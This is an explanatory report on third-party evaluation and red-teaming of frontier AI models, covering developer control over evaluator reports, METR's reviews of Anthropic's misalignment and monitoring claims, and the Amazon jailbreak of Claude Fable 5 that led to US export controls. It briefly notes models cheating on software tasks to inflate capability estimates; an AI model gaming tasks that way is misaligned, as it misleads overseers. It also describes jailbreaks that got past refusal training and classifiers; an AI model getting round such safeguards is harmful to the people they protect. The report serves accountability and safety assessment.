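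In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Another Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, reports that Anthropic then announced it was creating three tiers of access, with broader publication rights above the first. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, is in the first tier and METR is in the third.

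Under a different arrangement that summer, researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and gave the company a 61-page report. They agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Arrangement | What the developer controls | What the tester may publish |
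|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Written approval before publication | Non-commercial research that OpenAI approves |
| OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood, 2026 | Redactions | A broad summary, without independently disclosing the redactions |
| Anthropic's first tier | Approval before publication | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's second tier | Redactions | Its findings, plus public challenges to the redactions |
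| Anthropic's third tier | Narrowly defined redactions | Much the same as the second tier, but with employee-like access behind it |

The right to mention redactions is valuable even if the redacted material stays secret, because readers who know that something important is missing can put less weight on the report. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators stated that no redacted information was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

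A developer's power to approve reports is harder to see from outside, because the public may never learn that a report was written if the developer blocks it entirely. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strictly the published reports were selected. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, which gives those who want to be invited back a reason to be agreeable, though it doesn't show that any of them has softened a finding.

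### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 report has a section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reviewed that section using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They relied less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. Their agreement therefore counts for less with each more capable model.

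METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. METR did agree with Anthropic, but a headline reporting only that would omit most of what METR found.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders cannot judge how much weaker it is, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold each example. But in this case the omissions made Anthropic look better, and readers found out only because someone else had seen both versions.

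Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing the criticism to be published. The review was done under older terms, which METR expects later agreements to replace.

Anthropic redacted much more from METR's next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

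METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still includes its overall verdict despite the redactions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can check little of the reasoning behind these conclusions, so they have to rely on METR's judgment and independence.

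### What system cards leave out about red-teaming

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI recommends what outside evaluators should report, subject to security and confidentiality concerns. They should state which claim they tested, on what system, with which safeguards, and how many attempts and how much time and money they used. They should also describe how they drew out the behaviour and how they checked that the result was valid. OpenAI wrote these recommendations for other people's reports, but they are also a useful standard for its own system card.

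Published results often omit how much effort went into the search. OpenAI reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in the equivalent of an older Nvidia chip. For the four private organisations, it reports that testing lasted over a month, which could mean a large team working full time or a few people working occasionally. Effort can greatly change a result. OpenAI cites a hacking test in which the UK institute raised the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens, or word fragments. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit.

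A card may also omit the number of attempts and the number that succeeded. OpenAI writes that it mitigated all the private organisations' findings before launch, but that passage does not give the number of findings or attempts. Successes also need checking, because a model can score well by cheating. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take people about 13 hours. After reviewers removed the successes achieved by cheating, the estimate fell to about six hours.

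Readers also need to know which version the testers attacked and which safeguards were on. Some outside hacking tests lower the safeguards to measure what a model can do, and OpenAI (2026) warned in August that these tests do not show how its models ordinarily behave in public use. The four private organisations attacked a setup that mirrored the product, but unlike real attackers, they could read the reasoning of the AI model that monitors for misuse and immediately see how the filters had labelled their prompts. With that extra help, they probably searched the safeguards more thoroughly in a month than they would have with ordinary accounts. A success in testing therefore does not show how long an outsider would need to find the same jailbreak.

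OpenAI says that it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks, but it does not say whether the private organisations repeated their attacks after the fixes. A developer's own retest may miss a close variant of the original attack. After the pilot with METR and Redwood, OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

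The hardest omission to notice is a test that the card never mentions. If the pastry cooks ran five exercises and the card described only the two in which the assistant did well, each description could still meet every recommendation in OpenAI's playbook. The recommendations apply to one evaluation at a time. They do not include listing all the tests or reporting whether testers repeated an attack after a fix.

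Developers sometimes publish a model's safety report late or not at all. In May 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticised OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for safety.

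### Results before and after safeguards

Developers can test what a model can do without its safeguards, and how well the safeguards stop people from using those abilities. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) argues that developers should publish both results, and illustrates the argument with a small experiment on four models.

The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge by asking it chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often the model complied.

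| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Readers need both the knowledge scores and the compliance rates to compare the models' risks. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, but GPT-4o complied far more often. o1 complied about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro but scored higher on knowledge, so it could provide more of the dangerous information if both were jailbroken. The researchers describe the experiment as a demonstration of the idea, not a formal safety evaluation, and they chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily.

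They also compared what developers had published about the models of early 2025. OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for o1, but had not yet published a system card for Deep Research. Anthropic had reported the abilities of versions of Claude that seldom refused, but no results for the safeguards. Google had done the reverse for Gemini 1.5. Meta had published one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, Alibaba had published only basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

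At least two of these descriptions are now out of date. Anthropic now publishes the kind of results that Bowen and colleagues found missing. Its card for Fable 5 includes the share of hacking tasks that an automated attacker completed despite the safeguards.

The GPT-5.6 card also has both kinds of result. In the clearest example, OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI strengthened them.

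This is close to what a reader would want because it covers the model's ability, the safeguards' performance and a retest after the fix. The final 0% applies only to that one attack, and OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model.

### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, in two accounts

SecureBio tested Sol before release and published its own summary, which readers can compare with OpenAI's. For the main tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous biology questions. SecureBio used the version that OpenAI had presented as representative of the launch model and a "railfree" version that also had no trained tendency to refuse.

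| Subject | SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* | OpenAI's passage on SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | Record scores on three of four tests | Scores on all four tests |
| Reproducing published biology software | 82% for Sol | 85% for the railfree version |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | A record for the railfree version; the launch candidate refused | A record for the railfree version |
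| Dangerous content | Occasional hazardous information with the filters off | No mention |
| Help for experts | "Meaningful" help, with human input still necessary | "Substantial" help for some people, with important limitations |
| High-risk biology prompts | Refused 66% | No figure |
| Safe biology prompts | Answered 99% correctly | No figure |

The two accounts agree on every score that both report. OpenAI does not consistently choose the more flattering facts. It describes the help that Sol could give experts in slightly stronger terms than SecureBio does, and it omits a fact that would have made the model look safer, the launch candidate's refusal to evade DNA checks.

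The most important difference is the 66%, the share of high-risk prompts that Sol refused on BioTIER, which tests whether a model can tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. That looks poor by comparison with the best models, which refuse more than 90% of these prompts, according to SecureBio.

The figure may be missing from the card for ordinary reasons. SecureBio ran this test after OpenAI had released Sol to a limited group on 26 June, and OpenAI published the card on 9 July, so the result may have come too late. The passage is in a part of the card about capabilities, where a result about safeguards would be out of place. Neither reason would prevent OpenAI from adding the figure later, and it did update the card on 3 August with results from a new automated red-teamer.

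OpenAI's own biology tests were more reassuring. Relying only on its training, Sol avoided an unsafe response on 94.3% of the most severe prompts, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. A separate monitoring system caught 94.8% of a set of difficult biology cases. These figures don't contradict SecureBio's 66%, because the prompts and scoring were different. If a model answers a dangerous question with harmless general information, it hasn't refused, but OpenAI would count the response as not unsafe.

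SecureBio's summary also leaves out which of OpenAI's filters were on when Sol scored 66%. This matters because the top models achieve their scores with a combination of trained refusals and filters outside the model. If the filters were off, the figure describes only the model's own refusals, and the finished product would probably refuse more. If they were all on, about a third of the high-risk prompts got past all of Sol's safeguards. Without that information, the 66% is a reason to ask OpenAI which filters were on, but not yet good evidence against its safety claims.

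### Which omissions can developers justify?

The risk of misuse justifies withholding prompts, harmful answers and details of how filters work but, as with the bounty NDAs, it seldom justifies withholding the result. For example, OpenAI keeps secret four scenarios in which people use AI to create new biological threats, but it showed them to selected outsiders. It also reported that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts from red-teamers who attempted related tasks. A developer could still argue that even a summary would tell attackers where to look, at least while the flaw can be exploited.

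Developers also have good reason to keep test questions private. If the questions become public, later models may learn the answers in training and score higher than they should. OpenAI uses a set of 60 unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge for this reason. Developers can still publish the number of questions, the scores and the model version without spoiling the test.

When a test uses real conversations, a developer can reasonably remove transcripts and names to protect privacy. Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR, whose staff otherwise have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. A developer can still report totals, unless a group is so small that a total would identify somebody.

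Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for withholding information for outsiders to assess, since only the developer knows what a rival could use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment on similar grounds. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what had sped up Anthropic's research would give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

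That argument is plausible for research methods but much weaker for most facts about a red-team exercise, such as how many hours the testers worked or whether they repeated an attack after a fix. Computing power might be an exception, because it reveals something about a company's resources, but OpenAI published its figure of 700,000 GPU-hours anyway.

Some omissions are probably unintentional. System cards are long, and people finishing one before a launch can't include everything. A missing number may mean only that nobody thought to include it, so it makes sense to ask the developer before assuming that it hid something.

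### The US government report that did not appear

Government testers can withhold results too, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with danger or secrecy. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The targets included Meta's Llama model and products from three smaller companies, and company representatives attended.

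The participants found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Some of these led systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks. The researchers also tested NIST's own framework for managing AI risks and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful.

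The organisers completed a report, but NIST did not publish it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. One participant suspected that the cause was the new administration's opposition to diversity programmes. Most of these sources were anonymous, and NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

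The report was still unpublished when The Decoder covered the case in 2025, after the administration's July action plan had called for the same kind of testing. The danger of helping attackers could have justified removing the 139 methods from a public version, but not withholding the number of attempts, the results for each system or the criticism of NIST's framework. Without the number of attempts, the 139 methods show that the systems had many weaknesses, but not how hard they were to find.

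## What happened when one reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline?

In June 2026, US officials acted on another red-team report that the public had not seen, in which Amazon described one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The government's response led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models worldwide for two and a half weeks. Anthropic, Amazon and the Trump administration have each given partial accounts of what happened, which do not fully agree.

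### What Anthropic claimed on 9 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, but gave Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards against hacking, only to vetted organisations that defend important software. The case for releasing Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on its safeguards.

Without them, the model is very good at hacking. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, according to Anthropic's system card.

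In its launch post, Anthropic called the safeguards robust enough for a general release. It reported that they had stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tests, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. One outside partner sent the model harmful hacking requests, trying 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on some of them, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

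In the system card's summary, Anthropic described breaking the hacking safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It also concluded that Fable 5 gave no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, the model that answers most blocked requests.

### The jailbreak that Pliny announced

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what they said were the model's hidden system instructions.

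Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It argued that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and said it found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get dangerous content.

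Anthropic is in a good position to know which model wrote an answer, because it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Outsiders can't see those logs, and screenshots can't prove which model wrote an answer, so readers have only the two parties' word. The dispute is also partly about definitions. Refusal training is one of a model's safeguards, so talking Fable 5 out of a refusal is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but it does not contradict what Anthropic had claimed about its classifiers.

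### How Amazon's finding reached the government

Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 in the same week. Anthropic later showed their report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. According to her description, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused the first request. The researchers then found a way to get its help, and after several manual steps they had working test scripts. According to The Hacker News, the Wall Street Journal described the output as information that could aid cyberattacks and that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold.

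*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or because the White House had asked it to.

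At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

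Some early coverage, such as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), suggested that AISI's partial jailbreak had prompted the order, although that article also mentioned the reports about Amazon. Later accounts point to Amazon. AISI's finding may well have been more serious, since AISI had drawn openly malicious answers from the model and sometimes several steps of an attack. The government's reaction is therefore a poor guide to which finding mattered more.

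### Where the accounts differ

Much of what is known about that Friday comes from anonymous sources on each side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes several of them. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the account that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, posted on X the next day.

| Question | Anthropic and people close to it | Officials and people close to them |
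|---|---|---|
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to remove the models | Officials spent hours early on Friday urging it to withdraw the latest model |
| What did officials ask for? | Removal, because of a "national security threat" that they did not explain | A repair or a withdrawal, and chief executive Dario Amodei refused both |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It was simple, and other models could do the same | It opened a way to the hacking abilities of Mythos |
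| Did access from China matter? | Officials did not raise it when they discussed the jailbreak | One person told Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos |

The two versions of the refusal may describe the same conversation. Officials wanted the model repaired or withdrawn, Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify that, and officials took the argument as a refusal. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, but it could have paused the model and evidently chose not to until the order arrived. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a repair or a pause would have prevented the episode.

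The jailbreak also cannot explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no hacking safeguards to bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off one such company when the government asked.

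Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon in a separate dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied that the lawsuit was connected to the order. Because the government may have had other motives, nobody can infer from the order alone how dangerous it thought the jailbreak was.

Lutnick's later statements do not settle the matter, because none of the remarks quoted here describes a jailbreak or a test result. On 26 June he let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had assessed "diversion risks", the export-control term for the danger that a product reaches people who should not have it. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he gave the same reason for lifting all the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026)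 reports that he also wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Fable 5 returned to service on 1 July.

Amazon has said even less about its finding. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. When Fable 5 returned, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by its security chief, Amy Herzog. She wrote that Amazon's AI red team had helped Anthropic improve the safeguards, but she did not describe what the team had found.

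Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that they agree both versions are "extraordinarily strong". This is weak evidence, because Anthropic's post includes no CAISI figures or report, and Anthropic was describing praise for its own product just after settling a dispute with CAISI's parent department. If Anthropic's account is accurate, however, it is awkward for the department, because the praise covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order.

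### What Anthropic added on 30 June

On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had seen the technique identify a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its statement of 30 June named Amazon as the source and added that, in one case, Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. This makes the finding more serious, because an attacker with a working demonstration has less work to do than one with only a list of flaws.

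The earlier statement, of 12 June, was not false, but anyone who read only that would have thought the model had done nothing more than spot flaws. Anthropic published it within hours of the order and promised more details. By then, however, the company had reviewed the report that it believed had prompted the order, so it may already have known about the code.

Anthropic still calls the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. In its view, the technique reached only into the filter's safety margin. "Routine defensive work" is a reasonable description of how people might use the output, since security staff do write demonstrations of known flaws. It fits less well with Anthropic's list of restricted uses, published after the model's return. According to SecurityBrief UK, the list includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should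 block.

Anthropic mainly argues that weaker models could do the same things. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration: those three, GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. If this is right, Amazon's technique would have given an attacker little that was not already available elsewhere.

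Few people could check this because Anthropic did not publish the code samples, the prompts or the number of attempts each model needed. Amazon, which had the report, could have repeated the comparison, as could government testers with the same material. Moussouris, who had read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she says it does not pay her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison quotes.

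Kahn (2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook chief security officer Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that GPT-5.5, Kimi and other Claude models could review code for flaws in a similar way. The letter gives substantial expert support to Anthropic's position, but a statement about what those models can generally do does not replicate the test.

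Even an exact repeat of the test would not show whether the technique could unlock abilities in Fable 5 that weaker models lack. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. To find out, somebody would have to try the technique on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post does not describe such a test.

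### The repair and its cost

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, and that when it fails, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company does not report how many attempts it made or whether the block rate includes variations on the technique.

Readers know how often the classifier works against one technique, but Anthropic gives no figure for the extra harmless coding requests it blocks. Moussouris had predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. If the 99% is right, she was too pessimistic about the repair, though she was right that it would make the model less useful.

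The repair may also improve security less than you would expect from the block rate. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic lists among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. An attacker could therefore get much the same answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. Anthropic's claims about the repair and about weaker models are compatible, but if weaker models can find the same vulnerabilities, the new classifier provides less protection against this technique.

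### Does it matter that Amazon found it?

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic by the time of the order. It also supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, sells access to Claude through its cloud, uses Mythos to look for flaws in its own software, and makes competing models.

As a rival, Amazon might benefit from Fable 5's removal, but as an investor and reseller it would lose money, and its stake was very large. Jassy's remark that all leading models worried him does not sound like an attempt to single out Anthropic, and no public evidence shows that he expected export controls to follow. Amazon may have wanted to avoid selling its cloud customers a product with a known weakness.

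Amazon's motives don't affect whether the model produced the output. Anthropic examined the evidence and confirmed that the technique worked, which supports the finding better than anyone's reputation. But Amazon's motives could have affected which models it tested and whom it told. Every model that Moussouris names from the report is Anthropic's, so this part of the test could not show whether Fable 5 was easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's models. If officials took it as evidence that Fable 5 was unusually unsafe, they relied on a comparison it did not make.

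### Which launch claims survived?

| Anthropic's claim at launch | After Amazon's finding |
|---|---|
| Breaking the hacking safeguards is extremely difficult | Contradicted, if one narrow success counts as breaking them |
| Testers have found no universal jailbreak | Left standing on the public evidence |
| The safeguards stopped all progress on a set of hacking tests | Left standing, since those tests involved no attempts at evasion |
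| Fable 5 complied with none of a partner's harmful requests | Left standing, as the record of a separate test |
| Fable 5 resists jailbreaks better than earlier Claude models | Not possible to judge, though it refused at least one request at first |
| Fable 5 helps with hacking no more than Opus 4.8 does | Not possible to judge without a harder test |
| Any remaining jailbreak should be slow and costly enough to catch before wide use (an aim) | Not possible to judge from what Anthropic published |

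The finding did the most damage to the claim that jailbreaking the model was extremely difficult. Moussouris described Amazon's technique as simple, and Anthropic's testing before launch had either missed it or not treated it as worth blocking. Anthropic can reply that it meant serious jailbreaks. AISI had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions, so the claim was already plausible only if it meant something close to a universal jailbreak. The system card's summary does not make that distinction, and many readers would have assumed the claim covered simple jailbreaks too.

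The claim about universal jailbreaks has not been refuted, because nobody has published evidence that Amazon's technique worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Sacks described the technique more broadly, as a bypass of the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos. If the full report supported his description, the claim would be in doubt, but neither Moussouris's description nor Anthropic's supports his.

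Anthropic also said it wanted to detect jailbreaks before people could use them at scale. Amazon's tests could have been a useful trial of Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic didn't say in either of its statements whether its monitoring detected Amazon's researchers before Amazon told the company, so readers can't tell whether this layer of the safeguards worked.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". That is fair if a single success counts as a bypass, but readers can't tell from it whether the jailbreak produced a demonstration Haiku 4.5 could also have written or gave access to everything Mythos 5 can do.

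### Was the government right to step in?

Officials had good reasons to be cautious. Fable 5's underlying model was far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8, and AISI judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them. Anthropic itself had argued that such abilities were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Two days after launch, a company with deep security expertise and a large financial stake in Anthropic reported a way around those safeguards. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials.

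Only a small group could have known that Friday how much of the model's abilities the technique unlocked. If it had unlocked all of them, criminals might have used them before anyone finished investigating, whereas the government could lift a suspension as soon as the evidence improved. Sacks also argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. An official told Axios that other developers' models raised less concern because they fell below the level Mythos had set, which is at least a consistent reason for treating Anthropic differently.

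Anthropic objects that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one is enough to justify a recall would stop nearly all new releases. The company supports letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It says officials had given it only verbal evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out that summer even though testers had found universal jailbreaks of it, so the government did not hold every developer to the standard Anthropic feared.

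The suspension also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Security teams lost a tool for finding and fixing flaws, while attackers still had other models that could do similar work. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, SiliconANGLE reports. The order was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because on paper it restricted foreigners, including those in allied countries, but would have let an American criminal keep using the model with the same flawed safeguards. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

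The public evidence supports a short precautionary pause better than a two-and-a-half-week suspension. The case for a pause rested on not knowing how far the technique reached, and that uncertainty should have shrunk as testers repeated Amazon's work. If their results had been alarming, the government could have described them in general terms without revealing the technique. But much of the evidence that the finding was minor comes from Anthropic, and the government may have relied on classified information that would change this assessment.

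### What came out later

In July, members of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked about the order at a budget hearing. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told them that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. The department may still have consulted others, since officials elsewhere in the government had spoken to Amazon and Anthropic. But Kessler's answer makes it less likely that the order was based on an unpublished technical review by several agencies.

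In the system card for a successor model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model will allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but should otherwise block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5. Fable 5.1 is therefore meant to provide much of what Amazon's researchers had to get round the safeguards to obtain in June. The same vulnerability search would not count as a jailbreak on the newer model, though obtaining code to exploit the flaws could still count as one.

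## What does one disclosed finding show about a model's safety?

In June 2026, US officials reacted to one reported success against Fable 5, and most people who read about a jailbreak also have only one reported success to go on. A genuine finding proves that a particular failure was possible in one version of a system when it was tested. It doesn't show how often the failure happens, how much harm it could do or whether rival models are any better. The more likely such a success would have been even with good safeguards, the less it should lower your opinion of the model.

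### What a single success leaves open

Almost any model will fail if enough people attack it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, tested 39 models, and all scored worse under jailbreak attack than in their ordinary safety ratings. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof shows only that a successful prompt exists, while most of the safety claims in dispute are about how hard it is to find one.

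Models differ a great deal in how often they fail. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, the company behind Anthropic's bounty contest, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. Its November 2026 estimates include 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts on Neon and about 50 on Astra. A screenshot of one successful attempt would look much the same for both models.

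A finder's own notes rarely establish the rate either. Mara's lemon tart prompt worked once in five tries, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72%. Even this interval is biased upward, since she retried the prompt only because it had already worked. A fair count would leave out that first success and include only the four retries, all of which failed.

The harm a jailbreak can do depends partly on where the model is running. Resilient Cyber argues that the same jailbreak poses entirely different risks in a customer service chatbot and in an agent that can act on a company's production systems. Similarly, Kumari reports that Microsoft says people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

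FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave heads, compared four leading rival models by running the same attacks on each (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject, such as chemical weapons.

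| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks of Sol in every round of its own testing. "Red-teamers found a universal jailbreak" is therefore true of both Sol and Grok 4.5, although one of them was at least 200 times more expensive to break with FAR.AI's methods. The gap might be smaller for new techniques, since developers can train their safeguards against published ones. Nobody could have inferred a gap this large from one finding about either model. Developers' own comparisons don't reveal it either, because they are usually between a model and its predecessor, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out.

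### How far one finding should change your mind

Statisticians use a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly evidence favors one explanation over another. The ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Multiplying the earlier odds of the first explanation over the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

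Suppose a model's safeguards are either strong or weak, and you think the two equally likely. A test team has a 0.1 chance of getting past strong safeguards and a 0.3 chance of getting past weak ones. You know that one team is testing the model and will report the result either way. If it reports a success, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, so the odds that the safeguards are weak rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%.

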